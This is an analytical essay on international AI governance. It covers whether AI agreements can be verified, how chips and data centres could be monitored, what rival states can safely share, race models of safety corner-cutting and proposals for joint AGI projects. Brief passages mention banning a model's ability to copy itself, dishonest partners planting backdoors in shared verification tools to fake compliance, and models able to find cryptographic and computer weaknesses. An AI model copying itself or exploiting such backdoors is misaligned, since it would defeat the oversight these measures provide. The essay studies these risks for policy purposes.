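Civilian and military nuclear technology remained hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so governments could accept close inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets. They did not warn of any wider military danger, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

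Ships have many military and civilian uses, so inspecting shipyards would have exposed a great deal. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of warships without inspections. Governments relied on their intelligence services, which could recognise heavy guns and armour. This was enough to count battleships, though some navies understated their ships' tonnage. Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are easier to hide, so European countries agreed in 1990 to inspections with strict limits on time and place.

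Anti-satellite weapons are in the dead zone. American and Soviet negotiators tried to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might reveal too much about other American uses of space. Yet the same two governments accepted elaborate inspections of their missiles in 1987 and 1991, so distrust alone does not explain the failure.

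The pattern fits the theory, but the test is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. The theory makes firm predictions in only two boxes, which contain just seven cases. For the other 22, it predicts "modest" prospects, so either an agreement or a failure can be counted as support. Vaynman and Volpe also knew how each negotiation had ended when they rated the technologies.

The comparison of missiles with satellites is more convincing, because the rivals stayed the same while the two technologies changed in opposite ways around 1970. Missiles became easier to distinguish, and agreements followed. Satellites were simple and few when the two governments agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The agreements stopped after satellites became harder to tell apart and spread through armies and businesses.

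States can still sign a treaty in the dead zone if they give up on checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

### Where AI belongs in the table

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The differences between military and civilian systems will probably be hidden in their code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Governments would refuse, because a rival could use that access to learn about many other weapons and products.

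This forecast comes from the theory, not the data. The data set of 24 technologies excludes anything that only improves weapons, such as electricity, or forms a part of them, such as a microchip. Much of AI would be excluded on the same grounds. The paper says that including these technologies would have made its results look stronger, since states have never limited them, but that states had little reason to try. If AI is dangerous enough in its own right, governments may have a reason to limit it that they never had with electricity.

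Hickey's main addition is that the answer varies with the stage of development. He rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, of training data as low, of compute as low to medium, of finished software as medium, and of the military hardware that uses AI as high. Even the more promising checks have drawbacks. Developers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of data. An inspector could learn a lot about a model's purpose from that data, but an army that fine-tuned a model on reconnaissance photographs would be very reluctant to show them to a rival.

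Hickey also suggests comparing gains in civilian ability with the gains in military ability that accompany them. The closer the two are in size, the harder it is to tell civilian from military progress. In 2024 he judged that little civilian progress carried over to military use, because models were too unreliable for most military work. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computers came from general gains in coding, which suggests that this has changed. For cyberattack, at least, inspectors may no longer have a separate military step to find.

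AI in late 2026 therefore belongs in different parts of the table, depending on what an agreement would cover:

- General-purpose models are in the dead zone. Hospitals, banks and armies can use the same one, an owner can adapt it quickly, and an inspector who obtained the weights would have the whole product.
- The largest training sites are somewhere between the dead zone and nuclear technology. An observer cannot tell what a site is training, but there are few of them. Belfield puts the most advanced AI chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.
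- A missile or warship that uses AI stays roughly where it was before, since other states can still count it. They cannot easily see how much better the software has made it.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of possession. A ban on attacking satellites, for example, needs no inspection of satellites, because other countries can see an attack. But they can respond only after the damage is done. With AI, some of the behaviour that worries governments also leaves no visible trace. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that the American and Chinese presidents wanted humans to stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side had explained how this would work. After a missile strike, a foreign government can see the crater but not whether an officer considered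 the target or merely approved what a program had chosen.

### Would joint development avoid the problem?

A joint laboratory may seem to remove the need for inspectors, because engineers from every member state would already work there together and nobody would have to negotiate a right of entry. The engineers would know what the machines were training, and they would probably notice if someone diverted thousands of chips to another task.

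But those engineers would also learn far more than an inspector. An inspector might need to know only that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, while an engineer on the project would learn how the model was trained, which experiments had failed, and what the team planned to try next. Joint development therefore leaves the disclosure problem unsolved, and its members agree to accept the disclosure, as Urenco's owners did when they pooled their centrifuge designs. Close allies may be willing to do this, but they have the least need to inspect one another. The United States and China have the greatest need, but each would be giving its methods to the country it most wants to stay ahead of.

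Partners also see only what happens inside the project. Intelsat's members launched military satellites of their own, and Britain and France built nuclear weapons while belonging to CERN. A member of an AI project could fine-tune its own copy of the jointly trained model for war, or secretly train another model using what its engineers had learned. The project might even make this secret work harder to notice, because the member would have a good excuse for employing many specialists and buying many chips.

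A joint monopoly would make violations easier to identify, because any large training run outside the joint laboratory would be a violation in itself, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Inspectors would still have to find hidden data centres and check that permitted ones were not training large models. The members would also have to give up their national projects first. States willing to do that could agree to limit training without sharing a laboratory.

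### What the proposed inspectors would check

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety and security standards for training frontier models, monitor whether developers followed them, and help countries share the benefits. The monitoring would become more intrusive in stages. The agency would first check that companies had published the safety policies they promised, and compare those policies with the findings of government testers. It would then check chips remotely, and finally visit the largest data centres, where inspectors might examine only a random sample of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

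Limiting the visits in this way is a sensible answer to the disclosure problem, because an inspector who checks a seal on a chip learns little about the model. Belfield expects even this to take years, noting that the IAEA did not agree on its standard inspection rules until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. But the AI agency would mainly check whether developers trained their models safely and kept them secure, so an army could meet both requirements with a model for planning invasions.

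To make countries join, Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, equivalent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A registry would track each chip from factory to destruction, and Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from six companies. A country could not evade the agreement for long by stockpiling chips, because newer ones soon make old ones uncompetitive. The agreement would need active support from only a few governments, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production.

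Belfield acknowledges that countries might resent being divided into those that set the rules and those that must follow them, as many resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also considered chip smuggling relatively small. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which makes his judgement look too optimistic.

The larger problem is that China might be left out. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger over export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could raise standards among its members, but it could not tell Washington what Chinese developers were doing or reassure Beijing about American ones. It would therefore leave the most dangerous rivalry unchecked.

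Hickey models his proposal on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, read their serial numbers and watched them being destroyed. Hickey concludes that rivals should limit something narrow that both can recognise and both consider destabilising. For AI, he suggests bans on particular abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and limits on which weapons armies put AI in.

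He also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, states would test one another's models with standard sets of tasks and open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Allies would start, and the United States and China might later exchange results on less sensitive subjects. Testing reveals much less than inspecting the weights would, because testers can learn what a model does without seeing how its developers made it. However, a government could hand over a weaker model than the one its army uses.

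Hickey recognises a similar weakness in weapons inspections. An inspector can count launchers, but engineers can change a weapon's software after the inspector leaves. In 2024 he wrote that his idea of visiting data centres was too undeveloped to judge. Even under the INF Treaty, the United States and Russia could not settle a dispute about a missile's range, which is much easier to measure than a model's abilities. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

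OpenAI, one of the leading American developers, has also said it would support an international body, led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told journalists this in May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Lehane compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

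The plan would do less than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. Safety institutes test models, mostly with the developers' cooperation, and do not search countries for secret projects. The IAEA itself was never meant to restrain the five recognised nuclear powers, which keep their arsenals outside its inspections. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries such as Brazil but not the American or Chinese armed forces. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules made under its own government's leadership.

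OpenAI's later proposals were closer to knowledge sharing. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an American-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and give the technology to participants who followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that enforcement remained unresolved, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centres. By September, OpenAI was recommending common ways to classify and report AI incidents, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026).

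Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before they know how to do so safely, rather than to keep AI civilian.

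If the limit applies to every large training run, inspectors need not separate military runs from civilian ones, which is an advantage in Vaynman and Volpe's terms. But governments would also have to give up the civilian benefits of larger models, the kind of loss the French delegation at Geneva hoped to avoid by putting airliners under joint ownership. A ban on research would also be much harder to check than a limit on size, since a few people with modest computers can do some of the research.

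### Is a "CERN for AI" a distraction?

Some supporters of an inspectorate think plans for a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI", get in its way. People use the name for very different things, including a European rival to American companies, a safety institute, and a single project that would replace all others. These critics argue that the politically realistic version, a new public laboratory, would start well behind the leading companies and add another competitor. A laboratory that absorbed every frontier developer might reduce the danger, but they do not expect the companies to agree. The critics would rather have governments adopt a treaty with firm limits, then create an agency to verify compliance.

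This argument is strong against proposals to stop a race by building a new laboratory, but weaker against a group of countries that mainly want a secure supply of AI. It also assumes that governments lack the will to enforce rules more than the technical means to check compliance, when both seem scarce. The nuclear precedent does not support the proposed order either, because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than ten years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early inspectors gained experience on a limited number of research and power reactors, and the treaty's negotiators could then rely on an existing agency.

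### What inspectors could check by late 2026

AI is more visible than people suggest when they call it mere software, because large data centres are hard to hide. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the biggest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Satellites can photograph the buildings and measure their heat, and analysts can study power lines, water use and trade records. Hickey thinks these signs might even show whether a site is training a large model or only running finished ones.

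Checking the chips inside is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares three ways to confirm that exported chips are where they should be. On-site inspection is well established but invasive. Having an auditor direct staff through the building by live video is somewhat less invasive. The least invasive method, which is new, uses a trusted computer nearby to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes no more than two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres from that computer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

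None of these methods shows what a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Governments or cloud companies could already monitor power use, study records of cloud computing, classify the kinds of work that customers run, and inspect sites. The tools that a treaty would need most were still in research and development:

- meters built into chips to record how much computing they do;
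- "proof of training", which would let a developer show that it had kept to the rules without revealing the model;
- switches in the hardware that could stop forbidden work.

Researchers are also looking for ways to monitor AI chips when neither rival trusts a monitoring chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips as evidence of how its owner used them. Inspectors would need other tools to determine from this evidence whether the owner had kept the agreement. The method works only on machines that inspectors know about, and the paper leaves the search for undeclared ones to other research.

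*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export controls as a trial for wider agreements. This would give engineers practice and improve the tools, but China is unlikely to trust an American tool designed to keep chips out of China. It might be more willing to trust one developed jointly. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, discuss how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. They conclude that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The case for joint development is stronger for verification tools than for training models, since rivals could build the tools together and each keep its own AI secret.

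Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A slowdown or a limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify than a promise to keep AI civilian, because inspectors would not need to separate peaceful from military work.

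To check a promise to keep AI peaceful, inspectors would have to watch the training of general models, which may be the same whether a hospital or an army will use the result. They can find the large data centre where a company does this training, but the army's own work, such as fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a weapon, may need so little computing power that it could take place in an ordinary server room.

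## What can states share about AI without building it together, and does sharing reduce the danger?

Governments can exchange knowledge about AI without first agreeing on limits or admitting inspectors. If a country learns how to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, it can tell other countries and still use the method itself. It can also choose what to share, and stop sharing if relations worsen.

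There is a strong case for sharing knowledge about AI without developing it jointly. Countries are exposed to one another's mistakes. If a Chinese model with weak safeguards helps a criminal attack an American hospital, the United States would have gained from helping the Chinese developer improve them. A joint laboratory needs its members to agree on a budget, a site, voting rules and military use. Governments have often failed to agree on such things in the past, while ICAO's aviation standards and the internet's technical standards spread across the world. A country that shares some knowledge without joining a laboratory can also keep its best methods secret, which reduces the risk of a leak like Khan's theft of centrifuge designs.

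Sharing may not reduce the danger, for two main reasons. States may share only what is too harmless to matter, and some knowledge, such as how close a rival is, may make them race harder.

### What governments exchange now

The broadest exchange is the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists summarise published research on what AI can do and what risks it brings. Britain started it after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024. Full editions, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The US government backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

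The report contains no secrets and recommends no policies, so a government gives up almost nothing by taking part, and officials in rival countries can start from the same account of the evidence. For example, Xiao Qian, who helps run the security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the report's discussion of cyberattacks and biological risks to argue that China and the US should cooperate on safety. The argument appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the university. A shared starting point is a modest result, but arms control talks have often stalled because the two sides could not agree on the facts.

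Government testing institutes share more. In November 2024 ten members, not including China, formed an international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network's pilot exercise used testing software from two members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The exercise was partly meant to find out why different testers get different results from the same model. Until governments understand why, they can't safely rely on each other's tests.

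The American and British institutes went further and tested models together before their release. In December 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, while the best earlier model in their comparison solved 35%. OpenAI had agreed to give them access. The institutes could publish their findings, but they had no power to delay the release.

Contact between the American and Chinese governments has been much more limited. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and in November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. As Xiao and colleagues recount, the two governments promised further cooperation at a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025 and agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI. The November 2026 understanding about humans and military AI followed, but neither side has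 explained it. In two and a half years, the official talks produced general principles but no known exchange of technical information.

Unofficial talks have been steadier. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have held 14 rounds since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology. Shared terms matter because officials on a crisis call would need to mean the same thing by "loss of control". Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao therefore wants better channels for reporting major AI incidents, and joint discussions on testing.

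These essays come from a leading Chinese university and, as one might expect, put most of the burden of changing course on Washington. But they don't overstate what is possible. Sun Chenghao, another contributor, accepts that the two countries will find it hard in the near term to be open about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Indonesia and Argentina, endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. According to *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (IANS, 2026), the Vision covers new kinds of research institution, the use of very capable AI in science, and the training of scientists. The White House led the initiative, which also aims to widen researchers' access to advanced computing. *Don't be dazzled by fools'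 gold* (Curry, 2026) points out that the document is one page long and commits the signatories to nothing specific. So far the countries have agreed on a direction for research, but the agreement doesn't oblige them to share results or computing time.

### The warning about cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such a discovery is dual-use because a government can use it to replace a faulty method or to read other countries' messages.

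The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three American agencies issued a public warning. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

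Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Britain could confirm the finding, but it left the decision about publicity to Washington. Governments without such a channel had to rely on the public statements.

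Even on 5 December the two companies did not disclose the algorithms' names, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had also restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Their stated aim was to give defenders time. Defenders need that time all the more because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a practical attack were published, those adversaries might be able to read years of stored messages at once, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied.

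Withholding the details did less harm than it might have, because the remedy does not depend on them. The newer standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so a bank in any country can switch to them without knowing which older method has failed. The two companies plan to finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Few dangers can be fixed without sharing the details. The flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found, for example, were in particular pieces of software, and a programmer can't repair a flaw without knowing what it is.

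Days earlier, Anthropic had handled a different result openly. On 30 November, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the US government, it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the newer standards are based on, so that anyone could check it. The attack had no practical use against existing systems. Publishing theoretical results and withholding those that may be usable is a sensible rule, but here two American companies and one government applied it on behalf of every other country that uses the internet.

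Secrecy also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat and the price of Bitcoin plunged. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also argues that NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. Because the NSA reads foreign messages, it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret, and outsiders can't tell whether those reasons played any part.

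Future discoveries may be shared less widely. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that might require researchers to hold security clearances for AI cryptography work and let the government see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. American clearances normally go only to citizens, so rules like these could shut out allied governments' experts and many of the companies' own staff. Soghoian thinks that telling laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work. The companies similarly noted that other countries have laboratories too.

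The warning also helped rivals a little, because a government can keep a method secret and still reveal that it exists. Any laboratory that reads the warning now knows that an AI model can find a real weakness in cryptography that people use every day, and that the search is worth the money.

### Which knowledge is safest to share with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to sort the rest. They consider four areas of technical work on AI safety, and ask of each whether cooperation between rivals might

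- advance the most capable AI anywhere;
- help one rival gain on the other;
- expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid;
- give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into shared software.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival gain | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
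| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights from theft. They are the least risky to share because they mostly contain what all sides already know. The remaining risk is political, since countries and companies sometimes push for standards that suit their own products.

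Verification research produces the tools an AI inspectorate would need. Engineers who build them together may have to reveal how their chips work, and a dishonest partner might add a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, but they can also help improve it. A good tester learns how to draw out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to make the model better. Researchers found, for example, that models did better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built this into some of their models. Tests of skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons also need specialists who know things their government would rather keep secret. Rival states could start with tests for false or biased answers, where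 there is less to hide.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Chips bought for that purpose can also be used to train a dangerous model, although the other members would be more likely to notice than if the chips were in a national laboratory.

The conclusion is that protocols and verification are easier areas for rivals than the other two, though rivals need not avoid those two altogether. These ratings are based on expert judgement, not data on past leaks, and they cover only the risks. Protocols may be safe to share largely because they contain so little that is new, but they can still be useful. A common form for reporting incidents reveals nothing about how to build a model, but a country could use it to learn of a failure that its own developers are about to repeat.

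The December discovery suggests that the rating for evaluations is now too low in some fields. In April 2025 it was reasonable to say that tests assess a model without improving it. By late 2026 a model could be capable enough for a test to produce a dangerous secret, such as a method of attack. Two governments that tested such a model together would both learn the secret, so they would need to agree beforehand on who could see the results and who would be warned.

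### Locks and test explosions

American officials faced a comparable choice over whether to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which lock a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. They decided to share the idea, and in December 1962 a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech meant partly for Soviet officials. The United States wanted locks on Soviet weapons as well as its own because an unauthorised launch by either side could have started a nuclear war.

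Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the warhead. Unlike the reactor know-how shared under Atoms for Peace, a lock could not help a country towards a bomb. Sharing locks might still have had a military effect, because a government that trusts its locks can feel safe spreading its weapons among more units.

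Later locks were built deep into the weapon, and explaining them would have revealed more about its design. The United States did not share them with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. Pakistani officials also worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Shared AI tools raise much the same fear about backdoors. This history suggests that governments should exchange safety methods early, while the methods are simple and each side can build its own version.

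In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, two rivals developed a measurement together. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The treaty did not take effect for years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet experts preferred to use seismic waves, which instruments can record from a great distance. The Reagan administration suspected Soviet cheating and wanted a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

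CORRTEX required foreigners to bring electronic equipment to a live nuclear test, so the two governments tried the arrangement. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Both methods were used each time. Special devices kept the visitors' instruments from picking up signals that would have revealed details of the weapon. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules that drew on the experiment, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

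Neither side learned to build a better bomb, and neither had to accept the other's word about the measurements. Personal contacts from the experiment helped American and Russian laboratories work together to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. But relations were already improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the experiment was probably more a result of that improvement than a cause of it. The scientists also had an easier task than AI researchers would, because they had to agree on only one number, the yield, while no single number shows how dangerous an AI model is.

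### Can knowing more make a race worse?

Unlike the locks and the test measurements, knowledge of a rival's abilities helps a state judge how likely it is to win a race. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a short mathematical model called *Racing to the Precipice* to make a well-known argument that sharing such knowledge can be harmful.

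Suppose several teams are racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, set at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

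Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A is perfectly careful, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and B can win with any safety level just under 0.7. Winning this way gives B an almost 0.7 chance of a success worth 1, while letting A win safely is worth only 0.5 to B, so B will reduce its safety level to win.

A anticipates this and lowers its own safety level to 0.6, the point at which B no longer gains by overtaking. B would have to go below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth at most 0.3 to B. Letting A win is worth the same, because it gives B a 0.6 chance of something it values at 0.5. A therefore wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity (here 0.3 ÷ 0.5), up to a maximum of 1. A could be perfectly safe with a lead of 0.5 or more, but if it had no lead, both sides would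 keep lowering their safety levels until disaster was certain.

Suppose instead that neither team knows any capability, even its own, and that *μ* is 1. Each expects an even race. Starting from perfect safety, a team that gives up one percentage point of safety gains about one point in its chance of winning. Winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing, so that extra chance is worth half a point. The team also loses half a point, because it is now one point less likely to succeed in the half of cases it would have won anyway. Reducing safety therefore gains it nothing, and both teams stay safe.

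Solving the model for two teams, and averaging over all the capabilities they might have, gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) and enmity (*e*) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

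Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and the paper is known for this result. But no government can choose it, because developers already know roughly how good their own models are. Sharing moves them from the third column to the fourth, which raises the danger when skill matters more than corner-cutting (*μ* = 2) but makes no difference or reduces it when corner-cutting matters more.

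*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. It also varies how decisive the races are, meaning how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. In its model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the average danger, because rivals who learn that they are close compete harder, while those who learn that they are far apart have less reason to take risks.

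The difference comes mostly from the rule for winning. In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, however small the margin, so a team that knows the scores can see exactly how much safety to give up. If luck also affects who wins, the temptation to give up safety shrinks, much as it did when teams didn't know the scores. For example, two rivals who know they are equal, again with an enmity of 0.5, were certain to cause a disaster under the original rule. If each point of safety given up adds only half a point to the chance of winning, they gain a quarter of a point by giving it up but lose half a point, so both stay careful.

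Which version fits AI better depends on how much a small lead is worth. Leads have been short so far, which suggests the race is fairly indecisive, though that could change if AI speeds up its own development. Governments may also believe the race is decisive when it isn't, and in these models beliefs drive the corner-cutting.

Both models leave out repeated races, communication between teams and any way to check a team's safety level. Most importantly, they concern knowledge of who is ahead, whereas much of what states exchange is knowledge of how to be safe. A shared safety method makes it easier for every team to be careful. A team might use part of that gain to go faster, but it could also choose to be safer at the same speed. So the models give some reason to be wary of publishing exact comparisons between close rivals, and much less reason to hold back methods, protocols or warnings.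 In practice, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. A testing institute that reports a new danger also reveals how capable the model is, and Beijing learned something from the cryptography warning about what American laboratories had in reserve.

### No say and no access

Even when countries share generously, each still makes its own decisions. A government that reads every published test of an American model has no say in whether the company releases it, how carefully the company trains the next one or what the Pentagon does with it. Britain had as good a source as any foreign government seems to have had in December, and it still referred journalists to the NSA for answers. Through sharing, a state can learn that a rival is taking a risk, but its only way to stop the rival is pressure it could have applied anyway.

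Sharing knowledge about AI does not give a country a system to use. The country still needs chips, engineers and electricity to build one, or access to a finished model, which the seller can withdraw, as happened in June 2026. Open-weight models partly meet this need for as long as companies keep publishing them. Sharing alone suits the United States and China better than it suits most other countries because they build their own frontier models. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network of testing institutes. Its experts could help measure how safely a frontier model answers questions in Swahili, but that would not give Kenyan hospitals any more right to use the model.

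## Would one shared project for the most advanced AI be safer than rival ones?

Some researchers want to move development of the most advanced AI into a single project that several states own or oversee, to give more countries a say over it. They mostly mean AGI and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person. They argue that developers who fear losing a race will take risks, and that a single project could be more careful.

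### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) made an early and very strict proposal. One highly secure institution would have the sole right to train AI using more than a set number of calculations, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴. Governments that signed the treaty would make cloud companies block larger training runs, restrict exports of AI chips to countries outside it, and check on one another. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, a leading model of the time, had taken about twenty times the limit, so companies could not have trained another model that large. The consortium's own scientists would begin with models of roughly GPT-4's ability, try to prove them safe, and go no further until they succeeded.

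In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay he wrote in December 2024 after leaving OpenAI, Brundage proposed a civilian "CERN for AI" that would start small. Companies and governments would first develop secure chips and data centres, because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the project made. They would then do safety research together and agree on a plan for training more capable models. They would combine their compute and secret methods to build those models only after these steps, and would finally spread the benefits around the world. Nobody would have to commit everything at the start. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%.

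Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies, modelled on the F-35 programme. It would begin with one pilot model and grow if that went well. Belfield would not ban private training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to the partnership. It would pass them on to others once it had moved to the next generation, so outsiders would always lag behind.

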